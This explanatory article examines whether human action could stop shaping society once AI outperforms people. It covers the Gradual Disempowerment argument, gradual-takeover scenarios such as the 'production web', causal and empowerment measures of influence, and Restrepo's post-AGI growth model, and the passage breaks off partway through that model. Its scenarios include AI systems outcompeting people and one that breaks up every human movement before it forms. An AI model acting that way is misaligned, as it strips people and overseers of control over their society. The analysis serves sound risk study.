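# Human causal irrelevance: whether human action could stop shaping society once AI outperforms people in production, coordination and governance

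## The claim and its history

Human causal irrelevance is a hypothetical condition in which people are alive, and perhaps well off, but nothing they do makes a noticeable difference to how their society develops. The idea comes from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems become better than people at producing goods, coordinating firms and governing, firms and governments might stop needing people, and might then also stop responding to what people want. Whether this would happen is a separate question from whether it would be bad.

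A hypothetical country some decades from now illustrates the claim. Its people are richer than anyone is today. They shop, argue about politics and elect a parliament every few years, and some of them hold office. AI agents do nearly everything else. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools, money and other programs, whereas a plain chatbot only answers what someone types. Agents run the farms and power stations, set prices, draft the laws and advise the ministers, who sign the drafts because they can't think of anything better. When voters replace the government, the new ministers get the same advice from the same systems and sign the same drafts. When shoppers boycott a company that sells almost entirely to other companies' agents, its sales hardly change. The country's direction, perhaps towards ever more data centres, would be the same if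 everyone had voted and shopped the other way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same scene in its discussion of government, where people are nominally sovereign and vote for what they prefer, but citizens and even politicians no longer control the high-level decisions. The paper is the fullest statement of the idea, but the idea is older.

Human causal irrelevance is related to several better-known fears but differs from each. People who lose their jobs in mass unemployment can still vote a government out. Irrelevance presupposes that people still exist, so it is distinct from extinction. In a sudden AI takeover, AI systems seize power at some identifiable moment, but humans could become irrelevant without any such seizure. And if a few people ruled everyone else through AI, the choices of those few would still shape society.

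### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists at first worried only about work. The bluntest of them was Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics. His article "Machines and Man" appeared in Scientific American's 1952 issue on automatic control (*Vol 187 Issue 3*), under the question of whether such systems would cause widespread technological unemployment. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (Leontief, 1979) applied the usual measure of labour productivity, output per worker, to telephone exchanges. Calls per operator rise as switchboards improve, reach their highest level when one operator remains, and become infinite when that operator loses the job. Rising productivity therefore doesn't show that workers are still needed. Leontief made a similar point about the horses that tractors replaced.

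In *The New Economy*, a Time cover story of May 1983, Leontief predicted that "Human workers will go the way of the horse". A former French finance minister replied that people can adjust, "unless they're asses". Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, trace Leontief's remark that "Labor will become less and less important" to a *New York Times* piece of 8 February 1983.

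Leontief had argued in *Scientific American* in September 1982 that new trends in mechanization and computing were displacing jobs, and that the economy can suffer when displaced workers lose their purchasing power, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) recounts. Such predictions have not always come true. Acemoglu and Restrepo set Leontief beside John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 wrongly expected widespread technological unemployment. They argue that such forecasts fail because new technology also creates new and more complex tasks. People, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in these tasks, meaning that they give up less of other goods to do them than machines would. In the same model, however, if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages, nobody has much incentive to create new tasks for people, and machines end up doing everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo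 liken that outcome to Leontief's "horse equilibrium".

Even if Leontief's argument had been right, it would have applied only to production. The remedies he proposed in Time were longer vacations, shorter hours and sharing out the remaining jobs, all of which assume that people can still decide how society should respond.

A second line of thought is that people could come to depend on machines to make decisions. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which argues that people can never fully control advanced AI, quotes a passage about this from *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs. Kaczynski writes that humanity might "drift" into this dependence without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. As society's problems grow more complex and machines get better at solving them, people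 would leave more decisions to machines because the results are better. Eventually, nobody would understand the system well enough to run it, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

Unlike the comparison with horses, this argument explains how sensible decisions, taken one at a time, can lead to a loss of control that nobody chose. The outcome it describes falls slightly short of causal irrelevance, because people who could still switch the machines off, however harmful the consequences, would still have great influence over society.

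The third line, which Kulveit and colleagues also survey, describes AI outcompeting people without needing to attack them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks (those that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) included the possibility that evolutionary development would slowly erode human potential or core values. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that a sudden loss of power was unlikely and that he expected a gradual catastrophe, as machine learning made people better at getting whatever they can measure. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, probably including future AIs.

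Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's "production web" (2023) is the most mechanical of these accounts. In this scenario, companies automate internally to act faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals also close faster. Eventually the companies form a closed loop in which neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

Most of these accounts end in disaster. Critch, writing alone in 2024, put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, in addition to the other risks he saw. The claim of causal irrelevance involves the same mechanism but does not assume a particular outcome. People could lose the competition and still live comfortably for as long as whatever feeds them continues to do so.

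### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues combine these ideas. AI researchers normally apply the word "alignment" to AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to whole institutions. In their sense, a system is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, so an aligned system need not be just or please everyone. They apply the idea to the economy, culture and the state, and their argument has six steps.

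1. People take part in large systems such as markets and governments, which respond to human action and in turn shape the common future. At present these systems are fairly well aligned, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them aligned. One is deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
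3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the rest. Economic power buys influence over policy, for instance, and policy can then yield more economic power.
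6. If the systems become misaligned together, people probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

In the second claim, explicit alignment means that people strike, boycott, donate or vote because they want a particular result. Implicit alignment is harder to notice because, as Kulveit and colleagues put it, "we have never seen its absence". Their example is coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas do their jobs, mostly out of self-interest. None of them has set out to look after this customer, and nobody has to direct them. They serve the customer because the customer has money, which comes mainly from being able to do useful work. If AI does that work instead, the money by default stops flowing to the worker, and coffee sellers have no reason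 to serve someone who cannot pay.

Two figures from statistics available in 2024 show how large this circuit is. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces. The labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work, has stayed near 60% for more than a century. These figures measure the same economy, one by spending and the other by income, so adding them would be meaningless. Kulveit and colleagues take them to mean that human wants drive most demand and human abilities provide most supply.

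A sceptic could also point out that the labour share held steady through electrification and the computer, so implicit alignment has already survived a great deal of automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that earlier machines either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which left people free to move into more complex work. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but AI systems increasingly handle both the choice and the calculation. Much therefore depends on whether AI comes to cover nearly the whole range of human work. A century of stable figures can't settle that, because no machine of that kind existed for most of that time.

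The argument depends most on the third claim, that people's deliberate influence would weaken once nobody needs their labour. This is easy to see for strikes and boycotts, which work because a firm needs its workers and its customers' money. It is less obvious for elections, since a vote gets its force from law and from the officials who carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why elections could weaken too. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, as with states that live off oil, and a state that replaces its soldiers and officials with AI loses people who could refuse an order.

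All of this could happen without an AI system that seeks power. Companies and governments adopt AI because it is useful to them, and those that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. The ease of copying AI adds to the pressure to adopt it. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas running another copy of an AI system requires only *compute*, or computing capacity. Compute therefore limits how much work an AI economy can do at once, roughly as the size of the workforce does in a human economy.

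### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, and may even grow richer by owning capital or receiving a basic income, while their share of economic influence shrinks. The economy looks healthy by the usual measures, but more and more of its activity serves purposes unrelated to people, such as building vast computing infrastructure. For culture, they draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

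In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need, because people would be a small and unprofitable group of customers. In the political version, citizens lose basic freedoms and live under rules they cannot understand without AI's help.

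The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment is less clear than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues also class people as absolutely disempowered if they have lost any meaningful part in economic decisions, and compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, which live off systems they neither understand nor influence. Those cattle have enough to eat. Causal irrelevance concerns only influence, so it could occur whether people are comfortable or destitute. The prosperous country of voters and shoppers is an extreme case of relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence has shrunk until it is no longer noticeable.

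### A possibility, so far unmeasured

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence over society. It describes the risk as substantial and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, but it doesn't measure any loss of influence and leaves developing measures to future work. It suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. It also doesn't establish the thresholds beyond which people could no longer recover their influence. Critics dispute whether people would let their influence decline that far.

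By October 2026, general news outlets were covering the idea. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) appeared on 19 October, with a headline calling it possibly the hardest such scenario to stop. The next day, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) correctly presented the loss of influence as a possible future, not a measured outcome. It also cited an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. It is hard to tell from that finding whether the employees were losing influence, because a supervisor may be directing the machines or merely approving their output.

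Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, picked up the CBS story and linked it to everyday life: students who let ChatGPT do their homework, Meta's new personal agent Muse, and hikers stranded on a mountain after following an AI's route. These are cases of individuals relying on AI, sometimes foolishly. A student who hands an essay to a chatbot has given up some thinking, but these examples don't establish whether a million such students have also given up any say in where their society is going.

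## What it means for human action to make a difference

People can rely on AI for nearly everything and still decide their society's direction, much as a taxi passenger who can't drive still chooses the destination. To distinguish reliance from lost influence, we need an account of what it means for an action to make a difference. Philosophers and statisticians have developed one, mostly to interpret experiments, and it applies to whole societies with a few additions.

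### Causes as handles

On the manipulability account of causation, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this idea through several versions. The most influential current versions, called interventionist, come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward.

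A barometer shows why "in the right way" matters. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so a low reading is a good sign that a storm is coming. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't cause a storm. Pearl writes this kind of intervention as do(X = x), which means setting X to the value x from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes and every other mechanism stays the same. The probability of a storm given a low reading, P(storm | low), is high, but the probability given that somebody has forced the needle down, P(storm | do(low)), is just the ordinary chance of a storm.

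Votes could match policy without influencing it. Suppose one AI system advises the ministers and also writes most of the news that voters read. Whenever its output starts to favour a policy, public opinion and legislation both move towards it, so the laws match the polls for decades. A political scientist who compared the two would see a model democracy, even though the laws might have been the same if voters had come to want the opposite for reasons of their own.

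Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention are meant to exclude such cases. The intervention must be the only thing that sets X. It mustn't affect Y by some other route, as when patients recover because somebody gave them a pill and not because of what was in it. It mustn't share a cause with Y, and it must leave Y's other causes as they were. The causal effect is then the difference between the values Y would take if X were x and if X were x′, in given background circumstances. The effect depends on those circumstances, so the same vote changes more in a country whose courts enforce the result.

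Nobody can run this experiment on a society, but the account only concerns what would happen if someone did, so it also covers the moon's effect on the tides, even though nobody can move the moon. There is some dispute about whether an intervention must be possible in some sense. For human influence, it must be possible in a fairly strict sense, as something people could actually do. That rules out each person thinking as fast as a data centre, though people would certainly matter if they could.

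### The definition

Let H stand for what people do together, and Y for some large-scale outcome, such as the share of the world's energy that goes to data centres in a given decade. People are causally irrelevant to Y if, for every two courses of action h and h′ open to them together,

P(Y | do(H = h)) ≈ P(Y | do(H = h′)).

The sign ≈ means that the largest difference between the two sides in the probability of any result is close to zero. People are causally irrelevant without qualification if this holds for all of society's large-scale outcomes. The courses of action have to include people ceasing to contribute, even if somebody would force them to carry on.

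The formula has no definite meaning until someone fixes four things.

- **The outcome.** People might decide which songs and films exist and have no effect on energy use, so irrelevance to one outcome doesn't carry over to the next.
- **The time span.** Everyone who builds AI today is shaping later decades, perhaps through the aims they build into it. Irrelevance therefore needs a starting date, and it concerns choices made after that date. The span must also be long enough for a choice to take effect, since a new government changes little in its first week.
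- **The group.** The unqualified claim is about everyone together, so twelve people who direct all the AI systems are enough to make it false, even if the other eight billion are irrelevant.
- **The threshold.** There is no natural one. A gap of one percentage point is trivial if the outcome is a slightly higher tax rate and enormous if it is nuclear war. Influence comes in degrees, and "irrelevance" is a name for the bottom of the scale.

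Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "permanent human disempowerment" in which people survive, and may prosper, without meaningful influence over civilization's direction. They place human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but concede that the scale isn't calibrated and that a real assessment would have to specify how influence is spread among people and which decisions remain open to challenge. They also require the loss of influence to be permanent, whereas causal irrelevance could in principle be temporary.

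### The withdrawal test and the steering test

The definition covers two ways human action can matter. It passes the withdrawal test if an outcome would change once people stopped contributing to it. It passes the steering test if collectively choosing differently would change the outcome in a direction people could foresee.

Forced labourers on a plantation pass the withdrawal test, because without them there is no harvest. They largely fail the steering test, because the owner decides what to plant and who gets the proceeds. They still have some influence, since they can work slowly, break tools or revolt, and an owner who fears this may make concessions. The owner of an automated investment fund fails the withdrawal test, because the fund would trade as before if the owner did nothing for a year. But the owner passes the steering test, because the fund will sell its coal shares if told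 to.

People whose work is needed can normally help steer society because they are free to stop working and can threaten to do so. Forced labourers are needed too, but coercion takes this threat away from them. Automation would make the threat useless, because a strike puts no pressure on anyone if nobody needs the strikers' work.

The withdrawal test corresponds roughly to Kulveit and colleagues' implicit alignment, and the steering test to their explicit alignment. But both tests measure only dependence. Plantation owners depend completely on their labourers and treat them terribly, so passing the withdrawal test does not guarantee good treatment.

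Most economic arguments about AI concern withdrawal. The economist Pascual Restrepo's model of growth, for instance, is in effect a withdrawal test for production. People who fail only that test are not irrelevant, because an entire population could live like the owner of the fund, whose instructions are always followed even though nothing depends on the owner's work. People would be fully irrelevant only if they failed both tests.

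### How large a difference?

We can quantify the difference human action makes with a simple model in which society can go in one of two directions, A or B. With probability q, society follows the human choice. Otherwise, a fair coin flip that nobody controls determines the direction.

If people choose A, society goes to A with probability q + (1 − q)/2, because either their choice prevails or the coin decides and lands on A. If they choose B, society still goes to A with probability (1 − q)/2. Human choice therefore changes the probability of A by q.

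Another way to measure influence is by information: how much could somebody who saw only the direction society took learn about what people had chosen? The unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Here the coin overrules the human choice with probability e = (1 − q)/2, and the information that gets through is

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

At q = 0.9, e is 0.05 and about 0.71 bits get through.

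| q (difference made) | Chance of A if people choose A | Chance of A if people choose B | Information in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 49% | 0.0003 |

The bottom row is close to causal irrelevance, but it would be easy to mistake for a working, if frustrating, democracy, because people would still get the direction they chose 51% of the time. Reliably conveying a single bit of information would take roughly 3,500 such choices, or about 14,000 years at one election every four years.

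For small q, information shrinks with the square of the difference, so halving the difference people make cuts the information to a quarter. The two measures can also diverge. If an AI system that always picks A replaces the coin, human choice still makes a difference of q. But at q = 0.02 the choices can now carry about 0.01 bits, more than thirty times as much as before, because only people could have caused a switch to B. The difference made is the better measure of irrelevance because it doesn't depend on what determines the outcome when people don't.

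The information figures in the table assume that people choose A and B equally often. If they always chose A, an observer would learn nothing from the result, even at q = 0.9, where switching to B would nearly always change society's direction. The same problem arises in *Measuring causal specificity*, where Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues use information theory to measure how specific a cause is to its effect, with DNA as one of their cases. Their measure has no definite value until someone specifies the probability of each state of the cause.

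### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had already found a way round this in 2005. They took the largest amount of information that an agent's actions *could* carry, over every possible way of choosing among them, and called it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the formula

empowerment = max I(A; S),

where A is the agent's action, S is what the agent later senses, I is the information that each gives about the other, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions for A. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity. On a noisy telephone line it is the highest rate at which messages can get through reliably, and here the line runs from what an agent does to what the agent afterwards perceives. In the two-direction model the maximum comes from choosing A and B equally often, so the last column of the table is people's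 empowerment over society's direction.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues' first example was a maze in which an agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. On open floor, the agent can reach five squares in one move, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can reach two, so its empowerment is one bit. An agent with walls on all four sides can still perform all five actions, but its empowerment is zero because they all leave it in the same square.

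Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures what an agent could change, whether or not it does. They also remark that, by this measure, zero empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death. Under causal irrelevance, however, people could have no empowerment over their society and still be alive, with plenty of empowerment over their own surroundings as they cook, garden and raise children.

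An empowerment value is therefore meaningful only once we specify which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the components of the future an agent seeks to control. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show what can go wrong otherwise, using the example of a person with four possible goals and a robot that can offer one of two arrangements. In the first, the person can flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, which gives 9 bits of empowerment over three steps, but can never attain a goal. In the second, the switches don't work, but the person can attain whichever goal they hold. This gives only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised human empowerment would choose the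 first arrangement.

The same paper proves that empowerment sets an upper limit on how much can be learned about a person's goal from the course of events, and that the person's ability to attain goals sets a lower limit. So people with zero empowerment over an outcome would get the result they wanted no more often than chance, at least where the possible goals are mutually exclusive. But people who do no better than chance can still have high empowerment, as the switches show. Low empowerment over the things that matter is therefore good evidence that people have lost influence, while high empowerment in general is weak evidence that they still have any.

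### Chaos and trivial effects

Tiny disturbances in the weather grow until they alter which storms occur weeks later. Storms affect who meets whom and when couples conceive, so anyone who goes for a walk today has probably changed who will be alive in two centuries. If every change to the future counted as making a difference, no living person could be causally irrelevant, and the claim that human action could stop shaping society would be false for an uninteresting reason.

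Part of the remedy is to count only coarse outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. Whether something counts as a cause can depend on how finely the outcome is described. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest where heavy rain in April prevents a fire in May, but lightning starts one in June. On their analysis, the rain was a cause of the forest burning in June rather than May, but not of its burning at all. Similarly, a protest might determine which of two valleys gets a data centre first without affecting whether both end up full of them.

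Using coarse outcomes isn't quite enough, because a walk might also change who becomes president in 2150, though nobody could predict how. The probabilities in the definition should therefore be those that a well-informed person could assign beforehand. For such a person, the walk is as likely to bring about one kind of president as another, so the two sides of the formula are equal. Chaotic effects are like the coin in the model, which a slightly different breeze would have turned over, even though nobody could use the breeze to make it land heads.

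A drawback of the steering test is that it makes influence depend partly on knowledge. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time. If the connections are swapped, people usually get the wrong goal, although their actions affect the result exactly as much as before. They would fail the steering test until somebody discovered the swap and told everyone to press the other button. Not knowing what one's actions do is different from having no action that does anything, and is probably easier to fix.

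### When an AI system stands ready to take over

Suppose a minister drafts a law that an AI system would otherwise have produced the same afternoon. The law didn't depend on the minister, even though the minister wrote it. Philosophers call this preemption. In their stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The legal "but-for" test counts something as a cause only if the effect wouldn't have happened without it. The test therefore implies that Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

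Halpern and Pearl preserve the ordinary judgment that Suzy's throw broke the bottle by applying the but-for test under altered circumstances. If Billy hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw. The same test could also make Billy's throw a cause, so they add variables for whose rock hits and rule out alterations that interfere with the process that actually broke the bottle. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, found a simpler rule, which allows other facts to be held fixed only as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Holding actual facts fixed in this way never makes Billy's throw a cause.

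By this standard the minister did cause the law, and people who went on writing laws and designing bridges would cause those results too. They could still be causally irrelevant in the sense meant here. Halpern and Pearl say that their definition addresses a retrospective question, which is what event brought about an outcome, given everything that happened. Causal irrelevance is a prospective claim about whether changing one thing could change another, and for that purpose the waiting AI system counts against the minister.

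How much influence a backup leaves people depends on what triggers it. An autopilot that takes over only when the pilot lets go of the controls leaves the pilot free to turn the plane, but one that also undoes the pilot's turns does not. Similarly, if the AI system drafts a law only when the minister doesn't, the minister fails the withdrawal test but passes the steering test, because a minister who wrote a different law would get that law. A backup removes both kinds of influence only if it also corrects people when they depart from its plan. The example of Suzy and Billy can't illustrate this, because all that either of them can do to the bottle is break it.

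### Unused vetoes and relays

On an interventionist account, failures to act can be causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a plant that dies because the gardener doesn't water it. The failure is a cause because watering would have changed the result. By the same reasoning, even if a president has never vetoed a bill, each new law depends on the president not vetoing it, provided that a veto would hold. The power to veto can also affect laws without being used, if the people or systems that draft bills leave out whatever the president would reject.

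No number of signed bills can show whether a president's veto would hold. If officials and AI systems would ignore it, the veto is only ceremonial. Even a veto that holds gives narrow control. The president can only sign or refuse each bill, which conveys at most one bit of information per bill, and cannot use the veto to obtain a law that nobody drafts.

It is harder to say whether a relay makes a difference. A relay is a person whose action is a step towards an outcome, but whose action is determined by an AI system's output. Examples are a minister who signs whatever an AI adviser drafts and a bank clerk who approves each loan that an AI system recommends. Setting the clerk's action from outside would change who gets the loan, so the clerk makes a difference on a bare reading of the do-operator. But that intervention cuts the link between the system's recommendation and the clerk's action,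 and that link is what makes the clerk a relay.

The sensible fix is to intervene one step earlier, on what the person wants or believes. Suppose the minister came to dislike the draft. If the minister would then refuse to sign, and the refusal would stand, the minister has at least a veto and was never merely passing the draft along. If the minister would sign anyway because nobody could defend an alternative, the change in the minister's judgement doesn't affect the outcome. The same is true if the minister would refuse and the party would immediately appoint somebody who signs.

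Sienicki and Sienicki describe how, through many individually reasonable acts of delegation, "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". They focus on people's practical ability to shape aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, which can't be measured well by counting the people involved. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, rate an algorithm's agency partly by how directly it affects the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". A person who only relays an AI system's output mediates without intervening, so adding one to a process makes the system's impact less direct on paper but may change nothing else.

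Relays as a group can be in the same position as the forced labourers. If the law requires a human signature and every signatory stays at home, government stops. The signatories would fail the steering test, and would pass the withdrawal test only until somebody repealed the requirement.

### One voter and the whole electorate

A single vote almost never changes a national election. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act. When a candidate wins 6–5, the outcome already depends on each of the six winning votes, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. At 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a two-candidate election with a margin of ten million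 votes, each winning voter's responsibility is about one in five million.

In each of these elections, the voters together completely determine the result. Each person can therefore have negligible influence even when q = 1 for the group. People in large societies have always been individually powerless, so this is not evidence that they are becoming irrelevant in the sense used here.

The phrase "open to people together" is ambiguous, because some joint actions are possible only if people can coordinate. Voters could elect an unknown candidate in a landslide, for example, but they would have to find one another and agree on the name. If every combination of individual acts counts as open, irrelevance becomes nearly impossible, since there is almost always something that eight billion people could do in unison. Counting only likely behaviour makes irrelevance far too easy, since an electorate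 that contentedly re-elects the same party for fifty years would be powerless by definition. A reasonable middle course is to count what people could bring about if enough of them wanted it, using the means of communication they actually have. An AI system that breaks up every movement before it forms would then take away people's influence even if they could all still vote freely.

### Did people ever steer history?

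A sceptic may reply that AI can't take away people's power to shape society because they never had it. Leo Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (1869) shows Napoleon at the battle of Borodino giving orders that nobody can carry out, because the situation has changed before they arrive. Historians later credit him with whatever happened. Tolstoy writes that "a king is history's slave" and that the more people a ruler commands, the less free the ruler's actions are.

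Georgi Plekhanov, a Russian Marxist, made a more systematic case in an 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history. He argued that gifted people can alter particular features of events but not their general direction, which economic and social conditions determine. If a bullet had killed Napoleon in Italy in the 1790s, he thought, another general would have taken his place, just as Billy's rock would have done the work of Suzy's. Napoleon seems irreplaceable only because, by taking the position, he kept his rivals from showing that they could have filled it too.

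The American philosopher Sidney Hook disagreed in part. *The Hero in History* (1943) distinguishes "eventful" people, who happen to be in a position where an act makes a large difference, from "event-making" people, whose own abilities help create that opportunity. Hook thought that Lenin was event-making and that the October Revolution would not have happened without him. But Hook believed individuals could have such influence only when history could really have taken more than one course.

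This debate is almost entirely about individuals, whose replacements would be other people. Another general would have taken Napoleon's place, but without generals, soldiers and taxpayers there would have been no empire to lead. Tolstoy thought rulers had very little influence, but he still attributed events entirely to human action. He wanted historians to stop studying kings and ministers and to add up the countless small human wills that move history, as a mathematician adds up infinitesimals. Markets, churches and armies may follow patterns that nobody chose, but they consist of human actions and stop when those actions stop, whereas an economy of AI systems trading with one another would continue without them.

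The reply is convincing about withdrawal but weaker about steering. People may always have kept their institutions going without being able to direct them, somewhat like the labourers on the plantation. Wars that no participant wanted are some evidence for this, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol is evidence against it. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, with the stated purpose of saving it, and the layer has begun to recover. People therefore changed a large outcome in a direction they chose and foresaw. However, one treaty isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and nobody has yet estimated q for human societies.

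The sceptic is therefore right that any loss of influence should be measured from what people have now, which may be modest, rather than from full control of events. But even if people had never directed society at all, becoming dispensable would be new. An institution that can't run without people has to keep enough of them alive and willing to work, even if it treats them badly.

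## Production that no longer depends on human labour

No economy today could run without people. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models one that could, in which AI can do every kind of work and the supply of compute keeps growing. People in this economy still have jobs and on average earn more than people did before AI, but growth no longer depends on their work.

### The premises

Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms, as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of economically valuable work. Let ω stand for a kind of work, such as welding or diagnosing illness, and α(ω) for the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human effort at it. The economy then completes this much of that work:

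X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L(ω) is the human labour that goes into it and Q(ω) is the compute. While nobody knows how to automate welding, its α is infinite, and all the compute in the world won't produce a single weld. The economy has AGI once α is finite for every kind of work.

The other main premise is that total compute, Q, is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Restrepo also makes the standard assumptions that returns to scale are constant, so doubling every kind of work doubles output, and that markets are competitive, so compute and labour go wherever they add most to output and earn what they add.

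The premise about AGI is very strong because it covers physical and social work too. AI-controlled machines do the physical work, and Restrepo counts their energy together with their computation. For social work such as therapy, he argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a "human touch", and asks whether a patient would insist on a human when a tireless AI equal to the world's best therapists was available at any hour. Some patients surely would. The model represents their reluctance as a high α, meaning that it takes a great deal of compute to produce something they would accept. AGI therefore makes it possible to automate all work, but some of it may not be worth automating.

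### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless either the quantity of that work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the quantity of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Examples of supplementary work are crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and, Restrepo suspects, academic economics.

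Supplementary work can still be important. A society might care a great deal about having human judges, but its output could keep growing without more of them. Restrepo also stresses that which work counts as supplementary depends on what future people want.

AI eventually does at least part of the work in every bottleneck, although people may go on working alongside it. Suppose that only people repair power lines. The number of people then limits the number of repairs, while output elsewhere keeps growing. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of one more repair must rise without limit. Automating that repair takes a fixed amount of compute, and what this compute could produce elsewhere does not keep rising, so moving some compute to power lines eventually becomes worthwhile. The same argument applies to every other bottleneck, but not to supplementary work, whose price may never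 rise far enough to justify the compute.

Comparative advantage need not reserve a bottleneck for people. If people and AI specialised in different goods, the economy would produce ever more of the goods made by AI but no more of those made by people.

### Why compute and labour add up

The mathematics is simplest if all work is a bottleneck, so that AI does some of every kind of work. An hour of human work at a task with an α of 40 then saves 40 units of compute, which can go to another task. Human work and compute are interchangeable at that rate, so the economy behaves as if it had a single pool of resources, equal to Q plus the sum of α(ω)L(ω) over all kinds of work. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling the pool doubles output, and output equals the pool multiplied by a constant, A.

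That leaves the question of who does what. An electrician who could either rewire houses (α = 40) or sort invoices (α = 5) saves more compute by rewiring houses. Restrepo calls the highest α among the tasks a person can do that person's compute-equivalent units, or CEU. When everyone does the work that saves the most compute, output is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s)).

- Y is total output.
- A is the output that one more unit of compute produces.
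- Q is total compute.
- s is a type of skill, and H(s) is the number of people who have it.
- CEU(s) is the compute it would take to replace one of those people at the most compute-intensive work they can do.
- Σ means adding up over all skills.

The plus sign in this formula matters because after AGI, labour and compute each produce something without the other. Before AGI, they typically multiply each other, so a data centre with nobody to run it produces nothing.

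If people keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, output also includes the value of that work. This value depends only on people, and it is always less than the value of the compute that would replace them, because otherwise the economy would already have automated the work. It stays fixed as compute grows, so it does not change the long-run results.

### Growth, wages and the labour share

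The human part of the formula stays the same size unless the population or its skills change. As Q grows, the human part becomes a negligible share of the total, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

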